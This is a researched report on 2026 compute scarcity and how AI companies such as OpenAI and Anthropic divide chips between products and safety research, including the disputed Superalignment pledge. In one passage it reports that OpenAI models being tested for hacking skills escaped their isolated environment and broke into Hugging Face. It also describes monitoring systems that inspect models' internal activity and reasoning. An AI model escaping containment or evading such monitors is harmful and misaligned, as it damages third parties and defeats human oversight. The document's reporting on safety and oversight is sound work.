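# Compute scarcity and access to computing power for AI safety and academic research

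## What computing power is used for and how a shortage rations it

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for computing power. It is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. The most common chip is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images in video games, but the chips also suit AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Google and Amazon design rival chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively, and "accelerator" is the general word for all of them. AI companies need accelerators to build and sell their models, and so do the researchers who study whether those models are safe and scientists at universities. In 2026 there have not been enough accelerators for all of them, which raises the question of who gets compute and who loses it first.

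An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and training is the search for good values for them. The chips run the model on a batch of data, measure its errors, adjust every number slightly to shrink the errors, and repeat this for weeks. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over thousands. These chips must exchange results at every step, so the cabling between them matters nearly as much as the chips themselves. Before a big training run, researchers run smaller experiments to see which ideas are worth the expense. Inference means running a trained model. A single answer takes little computing power, but a popular product produces answers around the clock, and an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) may need hundreds of inference calls for one request.

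### Who competes for the chips

An AI company uses the same hardware for three kinds of work: inference, capability research and safety research. Inference is running trained models for customers. Capability research, which makes models more able, accounts for the training runs and most of the experiments. Safety research covers alignment (getting a model to do what its makers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches an answer) and tests for dangerous behaviour. A GPU can switch between these uses, so each hour spent on one is unavailable for the others. The categories overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably is safety work that also improves the product, so a company's figure for "safety compute" depends on which work it counts.

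Outside the companies, universities, non-profit safety researchers and independent evaluators (bodies that test other people's models for dangerous abilities) all need compute. A group needs hardware if it wants to train its own model or study the inner workings of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A group that wants to test a company's closed model needs access to that model, which runs on chips the company controls. In a shortage, the company may refuse access or limit usage. In the spring of 2026 the investor Tunguz noted in *ai compute crisis 2026* that Anthropic had limited its newest model to roughly forty organisations, and attributed the limit to both capacity and security.

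### Absolute and relative access

There are two ways to measure what a safety team has. Absolute access is the number of chip-hours it can use. Relative access is its share, set against product and capability work. An invented company shows how the two come apart:

- Year one: 10 million GPU-hours in all, of which 500,000 go to safety research (5 percent).
- Year two: 40 million GPU-hours in all, of which 1 million go to safety research (2.5 percent).

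The team's hours have doubled but its share has halved, so its manager and a critic could truthfully describe the same change as a big increase or a cut. The number of hours determines which experiments are possible, since some questions arise only in large models and a team with too few chips cannot study them. The share matters because safety researchers are trying to keep up with models that keep changing, and in year two the company has put 39 million hours into developing those models or selling their use.

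A company that reports safety's share of compute should also say what the share is a percentage of. Suppose the invented company spends half its year-two compute on research and half on serving customers. Safety then gets 2.5 percent of all compute but 5 percent of research compute. Both figures are correct, so a company that wants to look generous will quote the larger one.

### Four ways to ration compute

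When demand for chips exceeds supply, who gets them depends on price, contracts signed in advance, queues and, inside a company, the budgets managers set.

Rationing by price favours whoever earns most from an hour of computing. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an analysis by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, an older chip that the industry still uses as a yardstick, cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. A university group with a fixed grant of $100,000 could have bought about 58,800 hours at the first price and about 42,600 at the second. An AI company can pass the increase on to customers or absorb it. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost to the people who use them, so rents could rise much further before deterring buyers. The firm also brokers some of these rentals, so it knows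 the market well but has a financial interest in it.

Small renters can also pay more than large ones for the same chip. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and rents out part of its hardware, charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips until November 2026, when it cut the price to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much.

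The biggest buyers mostly avoid hourly prices by signing multi-year contracts. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year deals, and that one such deal can cover 24,000 to 48,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cloud providers like these deals because one customer is easier to serve than dozens, and because banks lend on good terms against a long contract. As supply tightens, the terms get stricter. Some renters have agreed to pay more than 20 percent up front. Tunguz reported that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, which is longer than a laboratory funded by a two-year grant can commit to.

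Long contracts also hurt smaller renters. AI developers have been renewing their leases on older H100 and H200 chips, which keeps hardware that smaller renters might have rented cheaply off the market. Even the largest buyers are not guaranteed supply. Anthropic has committed up to $567 billion to future compute, under contracts of up to 20 years, but still warns investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

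Shortages create queues when prices don't adjust. Cloud companies that rent chips on demand, without a long commitment, usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, so they run out when demand jumps. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 they had run out of every type of GPU, and customers who had chips would not give them up. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order by industry standards, half the providers it asked had none left. By March, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. University clusters and public research computers ration access through waiting lists and application rounds.

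A queue favours people who can plan early or wait. A doctoral student may be able to wait, but an evaluator with two weeks to test a model before its release cannot. In a tight market, commercial providers can also choose their customers and when each one starts, so their queues are not first come, first served.

Inside a company, managers allocate compute directly instead of renting it out under contract. In the spring of 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke of "very tough trades" because compute was short, in a remark quoted by Tunguz. Managers favour the work whose delay they think would hurt the company most. Slow service loses customers within days, and a late model loses ground to competitors within months. The harm from postponing a safety experiment may not show up for years, and may never be traced to the delay. This is a reason to expect safety research to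 lose out, though not proof that it does. Managers can also protect work that earns nothing, which no market will do. OpenAI promised such protection in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of its compute to one safety team.

People who need compute for safety research face different risks depending on where they work. A safety team inside a company may hardly notice a jump in rental prices, but it may lose half its chips through a single management decision. A university group doesn't face that risk, but every change in price, contract terms and waiting time affects it.

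### Supply in late 2026

Memory is the tightest part of the supply chain. A GPU can only calculate as fast as memory chips feed it data, and AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind made by stacking ordinary memory chips called DRAM. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that SK Hynix, the leader in high-bandwidth memory, has reportedly sold its entire 2026 output. Data centres are on course to take about 70 percent of all memory made in 2026. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start up.

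Spending has therefore raised memory prices much more than output. According to Counterpoint research figures published in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, up 369 percent in a year, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent. This implies that revenue per unit shipped rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, links the rise in GPU prices to the same shortage. The shortage has also affected the rental market. SemiAnalysis found that early in the year server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in parts costs, which led some cloud operators to delay or cancel new installations.

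The memory shortage looks unlikely to end soon. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028, according to Herbst (2026) in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. A memory seller gains when buyers believe this, but CSIS, which has less at stake, similarly judges in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that SK Hynix's planned factories are unlikely to ease the shortage until at least late 2027.

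The rental market has started to show signs of excess supply. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. An index of actual rental deals showed that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 24 percent since mid-October, Parekh reports, and Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* adds that some developers seem to have committed to more servers than they can use.

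This does not show that the shortage is over. Rents for another Nvidia chip, the B200, had slipped from their November peak but were still 48 percent higher than in late August. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour for the H200s that Anthropic gave up. That is below the market rate of $6.53 but more than twice what the closely related H100 cost in March on a one-year contract, although the comparison is rough because the terms may differ. The memory shortage limits how many new servers arrive and what they cost, while rents reflect this month's demand for machines already running. Memory makers favour AI products over ordinary DRAM, so accelerators can keep arriving even while phone and PC makers go short. JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already raises the risk of later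 overcapacity.

The easing may be real for groups that rent small clusters. Musk said in late November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has reason to deny a general slump, but the company's own price cuts fit his claim that small deployments were getting cheaper. Universities and non-profits mostly rent well below 5,000 GPUs, so they stand to gain if the lower prices last.

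### Who uses the world's AI compute

The leading AI developers probably use less of the world's AI computing power than their fame suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures the AI chips running in data centres in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. It estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The world total is less certain because nobody knows how long chips sit between sale and use. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it is six months, about 12 million were. OpenAI's share was therefore roughly 10 to 15 percent.

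Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20 and 30 percent of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta own about a third, but Epoch AI guesses that their AI labs use only around half of that, or 15 percent of the world total. All five developers together probably used under half, although the upper ends of these ranges, plus up to 5 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic models that run on other companies' clouds, add up to about 50 percent. Epoch AI calls the estimates more tentative than its usual work. They are also a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If the two began with 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would double their share in two and a half years.

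Most of the AI compute that might seem available to universities and safety researchers, half the world's total, is already in use. Meta uses its chips to choose what people see on Instagram, about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and other companies run smaller language models, image generators and biology software. The owners will release chips to someone who pays more or signs a longer contract, so a university faces the same rationing as before.

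One stock of chips also can't easily substitute for another. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transfer delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its other sites. SpaceX then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If a company that builds data centres can't easily combine its own, a university can't assemble a large training run from spare hours on several clouds. A safety team inside a company has even fewer options, because its most important experiments involve unreleased models, which its employer will be reluctant to copy onto outsiders' machines for fear of theft. If managers cut the team's allocation, cheap chips elsewhere do little to help.

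## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged 20 percent of its compute to the problem the team would work on. Ten months later, it closed the team. People who had worked on the team told reporters that it never received close to that share, while OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its promise. The dispute gives outsiders a rare view of how an AI company allocates its compute.

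### The announcement and its wording

The team focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and admitted it had no way to control one. Its existing methods relied on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. These methods fail once a model's work is too difficult for people to judge.

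Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes their plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. They would first use AI systems to help people judge work that was too hard to check unaided. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. The plan probably needed more compute than most safety projects, because it involved training and running large models throughout, and in its last stage AI would do much of the work of human researchers.

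OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it wrote that it would dedicate the same 20 percent "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main bet in basic research but said it expected many teams to contribute. The first passage suggests that the compute belonged to the team, while the second assigns it to a research problem that other teams might also work on.

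The words "secured to date" also seem to limit the pledge to chips OpenAI owned or had under contract in July 2023. Leike left out the phrase when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips due for delivery in 2026. Someone who followed the news in 2023 could easily have concluded that safety research would get a fifth of all of OpenAI's compute.

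### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

The fullest account of what happened inside the company is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which is based on interviews with about six people who knew the team's work. According to these sources, OpenAI gave each research team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Researchers who started a project between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, or GPUs beyond their team's allocation.

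The Superalignment team's regular budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The four-year pledge therefore depended on sixteen quarterly budgets. The team could not say how much compute it was owed in any of them, because nobody had settled how to calculate the amount. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

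The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody has published a list of the abandoned experiments, so outsiders can't judge how much the field lost.

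### The board crisis and the end of the team

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over the team's compute.

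The sources disagreed about how much the crisis mattered. Five said that the team's access to compute got worse afterwards, while one objected to this account and said that the problems had existed from the beginning. The problems could have existed from the beginning and then worsened, but the two accounts suggest different explanations. If the serious trouble began in November, the team suffered mainly because its protector had lost a power struggle, whereas trouble dating from July would mean that OpenAI never budgeted for its pledge.

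Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

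Apart from Leike, the people who described the shortage did so anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs and others their OpenAI shares, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back vested equity from anyone who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, and that OpenAI had never used it and would change it. People who lose a budget dispute have a reason to describe it unfavourably. But these sources took a financial risk by talking, and they agreed on the main point, though not on the timing.

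### The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the AI blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told the magazine that the team actually had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

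Leike complained to Murati, who, according to the New Yorker, told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, it supports the source who told Kahn that the trouble began at the start. It also makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was saving the compute for later. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because they expected to get the compute.

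The age of the hardware matters because newer chips do more in an hour. If the old cluster's chips ran at half the speed of the company's average chip, a team with 2 percent of the company's chip-hours would have only 1 percent of its computing power. Old hardware can also make an experiment impossible if the model under study needs more memory or faster connections between chips than the cluster has.

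Even so, 1 to 2 percent was a lot of compute in absolute terms. The New Yorker estimated that the promised fifth might be worth more than $1 billion, which would put the whole stock above $5 billion. If that value is spread evenly over four years, 1 to 2 percent of the stock for ten months comes to roughly $10 million to $20 million, or $400,000 to $800,000 for each of the 25 staff. This is a rough guess, partly because the old chips were worth less than the average. Most university groups would have regarded the team as rich, though it had much less compute than OpenAI had promised, and much less than the colleagues whose models it was supposed to make safe.

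### What 20 percent could mean

The three readings that Kahn's source listed lead to very different amounts. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that they kept running for four years:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
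| Most of it in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The first reading gives the team four times as much compute as the other two. It is also the most natural, because a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years gives the project a fifth of their output each year.

The second reading reaches 20 percent only by comparing four years of use with a single year of output. The chips produce 400 units over the four years, and 20 units is only 5 percent of that.

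Delivering most of the compute late has some merit, because the team's needs would have grown with time. It planned to build an automated researcher first and then use vast amounts of compute to run it. But if the compute is mainly due in the fourth year, the team has almost no grounds for complaint in the first three. Late compute also can't help with early experiments, and Kahn's sources said managers were already refusing the team's requests. A late start makes the full amount harder to deliver, too. If the right total is 80 units and the team gets 1 unit in each of the first three years, OpenAI owes it 77 units in the fourth, which is more than three-quarters of everything the original chips can do that year.

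Growth in OpenAI's total compute changes the picture again. "Secured to date" makes the pledge a quantity floor, which reserves a fixed amount of compute. A share floor would reserve a percentage of whatever compute the company has at the time. The two are identical on the day of the promise and then drift apart. If total compute quadruples in a year, it goes from 100 units to 400, and the reserved 20 units fall from a fifth of the total to a twentieth. If it quadruples again, the same 20 units are 1.25 percent. Even if total compute only doubles each year, the reserved share drops to 2.5 percent after three years. (The fixed amount would become a larger share if supply fell.)

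The quadrupling is only an example, but OpenAI has committed to buying far more compute than it held in 2023. A letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. The New Yorker estimated the value of the promised fifth at $1 billion, which is less than 0.2 percent of those two contracts combined. The comparison is loose, since the contracts run for years and the price of computing changes. Still, OpenAI could probably deliver all the compute it literally promised in 2023 for a small share of what it spends on computing.

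Dilution also affects how to read the New Yorker's figure. If OpenAI's total compute had quadrupled by the time the team closed, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would have equalled 4 to 8 percent of the July 2023 stock. That is about what the team should have received if the pledge meant 5 percent a year, so OpenAI might have been roughly on schedule under this least generous reading. This is only a possibility, because it assumes very fast growth within ten months and ignores the poor quality of the chips. It also fits badly with Murati's reported view that the pledge was unrealistic, since 5 percent a year would have been fairly easy to provide.

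### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In July 2024 five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. They asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a letter that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. He did not say what percentage was currently going to safety work. Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

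OpenAI's announcement said that it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team could not claim all of the 20 percent. If other groups had used a large amount of compute to work on aligning superintelligence, OpenAI could have kept its pledge while turning down Leike's requests. Neither Kwon nor Altman named such a group or said how much compute it used.

The larger change in 2024 was in what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI had dedicated it to aligning superintelligence, and had described this as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. A year later Kwon and Altman spoke of safety in general, which could include filtering harmful requests or training a model to refuse them. OpenAI would have to do that work anyway to sell its products, so it might reach 20 percent without adding any compute.

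Altman's version also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, it promised a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, far more than the company had offered in 2023. He introduced it as something OpenAI had said the previous July, so he probably didn't mean to enlarge the commitment. But the pledge now exists in one version with a very large amount of compute and a loose definition of safety, and another with a small amount and a strict definition. OpenAI has not said which version it wants to be held to.

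### The case for spreading safety researchers around

OpenAI also had a reason for preferring to spread safety work across many teams rather than keep it in one. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on models that did not yet exist.

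Two years later, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, made a stronger version of the argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026), arguing that practical progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better behaved and was also the key to the first AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, became possible only after researchers had built models that reason in writing. If safety methods come from building new models, safety researchers should work alongside the people who build them. They would also see the newest systems early and could share the hardware that trains them.

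This is a good argument about where researchers should work, but it doesn't settle who controls their chips. A safety researcher on a training team depends on the compute budget of a manager who has a model to deliver. When chips run short, that manager has reason to put the release first, and no separate budget line records the choice. Spreading researchers across teams also suits some work better than others. A study of how the current model deceives its users fits easily into a product team, but a study of how to supervise a system that nobody has built yet, which is the kind of research the Superalignment team existed to do, may not fit into any existing team.

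OpenAI kept an alignment team. A member of the team who writes under the name roon said in 2026 that it was among the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most compute. According to roon, the team looks for deceptive behaviour, trains models to confess to misconduct and studies how to supervise their reasoning, much as the Superalignment team did. Roon added that when OpenAI closes a team, the cause usually has more to do with the people than with the work. Thezvi accepts that this research is useful but doubts that it amounts to a serious plan for superintelligence.

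Roon's claim is the most direct evidence that safety research has recovered at OpenAI. As an insider, Roon should know, but is also an interested party and gave no figures. "One of the most compute-rich" programmes could still have a small share if one or two training programmes use nearly all the compute. OpenAI has meanwhile closed other safety groups, including AGI Readiness. In its summary of the New Yorker investigation, Tech Brew wrote that the company had shut most of its safety teams. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but was vague when the reporters asked for details.

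### Safety compute in 2026

OpenAI's next use of a 20 percent figure in connection with safety had a different meaning. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have hacking abilities dangerous enough to reach the highest risk level in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had already been tightening the security of its research computers. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

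OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company introduced. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers.

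This 20 percent is unrelated to the pledge. It is a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work alone, so if that work takes up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring takes up another 2 percent. The monitoring also guards existing models, while the pledge was for research into how to align future ones. But under Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could presumably count it as a safety effort. If the company monitored everything it ran at this rate, every 100 hours of ordinary computing would need 20 hours of monitoring. Monitoring would then take up a sixth of all compute, bringing OpenAI most of the way to 20 percent without any alignment research.

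The August restrictions show that managers can move chips quickly when they want to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after 7 August, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent. Much of the hardware therefore went to other models instead of standing idle. The figures are broken down by model class, not by purpose, so they don't show how much of the freed capacity went to safety research.

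Much of the work on Astra had to stop until OpenAI had moved it to more secure computers, and the company moved safety and alignment projects first. Such priority may be worth more to a safety team than a percentage of compute, because it gives early access to the newest model on suitable hardware. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had most of its compute on the oldest cluster. But OpenAI gave safety projects priority during an emergency, after its models had broken into another company.

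None of OpenAI's posts about these changes gives the share of compute that goes to safety research. That share may soon matter more than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also do safety or alignment research. The Superalignment team had a similar goal, but it wanted an automated researcher specifically for alignment, while a general one can work on anything. If AI systems do most of the research, the division of compute between safety and capability research will largely determine how much of each gets done, because hiring more people could no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

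### Why nobody could enforce the pledge

The pledge's vague wording did a lot of damage. OpenAI might have settled the dispute over which teams could use the compute by naming them, and it could have clarified the baseline by disclosing, even if only to its board, how much compute it had secured by July 2023. The missing schedule was a deeper problem. OpenAI had four years to deliver and no minimum for any single year, so it could refuse the team's requests every quarter without clearly breaking its word. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading the company still has time.

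Even a precise pledge might have failed, because the people who made it also controlled the chips. OpenAI made the pledge in a blog post, set no penalty for breaking it, and gave nobody outside management the power to overrule a budget. Leike could appeal only to executives such as Murati, who had helped make the decisions he was complaining about. After Sutskever lost his influence, the team had nobody powerful enough to insist that the company keep its promise.

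Staff could put pressure on OpenAI by resigning, and the pledge's value as a retention tool suggests that the company cared about losing them. But safety researchers who resigned could no longer argue for compute inside the company. At least six other safety researchers, from several teams, had left OpenAI in the months before Kahn's article. The resignations embarrassed the company and led to the senators' letter, but the team no longer existed by then.

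Outsiders did not know how much compute OpenAI had, how much the Superalignment team received or what else the company counted as safety. Departing employees who did know risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. The first public figure for the team's share came from anonymous sources, almost two years after the team closed. An independent audit of compute use, which some researchers now propose, could have produced a figure while the team could still have received the compute. Senators were right to ask about the pledge in 2024, but their letter did not oblige OpenAI to give a figure.

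## How Anthropic and Google divided scarce compute in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research compute went to safety, the kind of figure senators had asked OpenAI for two years earlier. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic filed a share prospectus that described how it buys chips and moves them between uses. There is less evidence about Google, and it comes mainly from press reports about one researcher who lost chips and left.

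### One pool, bought years ahead

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a more reliable source on the company's spending than a blog post, because investors can sue if the filing misleads them. An S-1 contains the prospectus that a company must file before it sells shares to the American public.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can stand in for another. Managers divide the pool between customers, research, building new models and the company's own needs. Anthropic says it plans and assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". On this description, no chips are permanently reserved for safety researchers or anyone else.

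A single pool of chips could keep a safety team from being left with the oldest hardware. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did most of its work on the company's oldest cluster. But a single pool also lets managers take chips from the team at any time, since they don't have to break up a dedicated cluster. If Anthropic doesn't plan its compute by workload, its ordinary accounts may not show what safety research costs.

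Anthropic needed special software to make its chips interchangeable, because it uses accelerators from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and a program written for one kind will not run on another without changes. Forlini reports that the company spent years building an "orchestration layer" that assigns work to particular chips and clouds. Anthropic still warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated hardware that is poorly suited to the new needs.

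Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments signed well before the chips start work, so the amount it has to divide depends on decisions made years earlier. Of the total of up to $567 billion, Forlini attributes $417 billion to deals that begin in 2026 or 2027. The other $125 billion to $150 billion pays for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic also agreed to deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

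These contracts affect safety research in two ways. Because Anthropic can't quickly add to its total compute, extra compute for one use in a given month mostly has to come from another. Anthropic must also pay for the contracts whether or not its sales keep growing. The full $567 billion equals about twelve years of sales at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. Revenue may grow fast enough to make that manageable, but if it doesn't, managers will have a strong reason to move chips from research to serving paying customers.

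Anthropic has one check on management that the Superalignment team lacked. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove directors who will form a majority of the board. The trustees might be sympathetic to a safety team that lost its chips, but choosing directors would give them only indirect influence over the compute budget. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder questions.

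### What paying customers get

Gan calculates from the financial statements in the prospectus that Anthropic spent at most 38 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

"Everything else" includes research, safety research among it, as well as model development, Anthropic's own use of its models, and answers to non-paying users. The percentages are shares of dollars, so they would differ from shares of chip-hours if, say, customers' requests ran on cheaper hardware than training did.

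An earlier estimate from Epoch AI used a different method and came close to the 2025 figure. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year and expected $4.5 billion in revenue with a gross margin of 40 percent. That margin leaves 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of providing the service. If all of that paid for inference, serving customers accounted for 40 percent of the $6.8 billion spent on training and inference combined. This is slightly above Gan's ceiling of 38 percent, which would be expected if some of the $2.7 billion paid for things other than compute.

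Customers could have received more compute in 2026 even though the ceiling on their share fell. Gan calculates that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. If total compute grew in proportion, from 100 units to 400, and customers received exactly 38 percent and then 27 percent of it, their compute would have grown from 38 units to 108.

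Anthropic states in the prospectus that demand for its compute has historically exceeded the capacity available. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *硅谷AI现状：谁有算力谁是爹* (2026), the deal with SpaceX in May brought Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the company raised its usage limits for programmers at the same time.

Keeping chips in research while customers wait is expensive. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. But paying customers used only part of that compute. If their share was no more than 27 percent, as in the first half of the year overall, each dollar of compute spent on serving them brought in more than seven dollars. An additional dollar spent this way might bring in less than that average, but probably still a good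 deal, since demand exceeded capacity.

Gan concludes that Anthropic deliberately sells less compute than it could to keep some for research, and so values that compute above the revenue it would bring. Anthropic's description of itself in its prospectus as "first and foremost a research lab" supports this reading. But research compute is valuable partly because it helps the company stay ahead of rivals, and a company can hold back chips from its customers for years without giving many of them to safety research.

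### What the 6 percent counts

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It also published its own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research took about 12 percent. The two shares could overlap because AI agents can do safety work.

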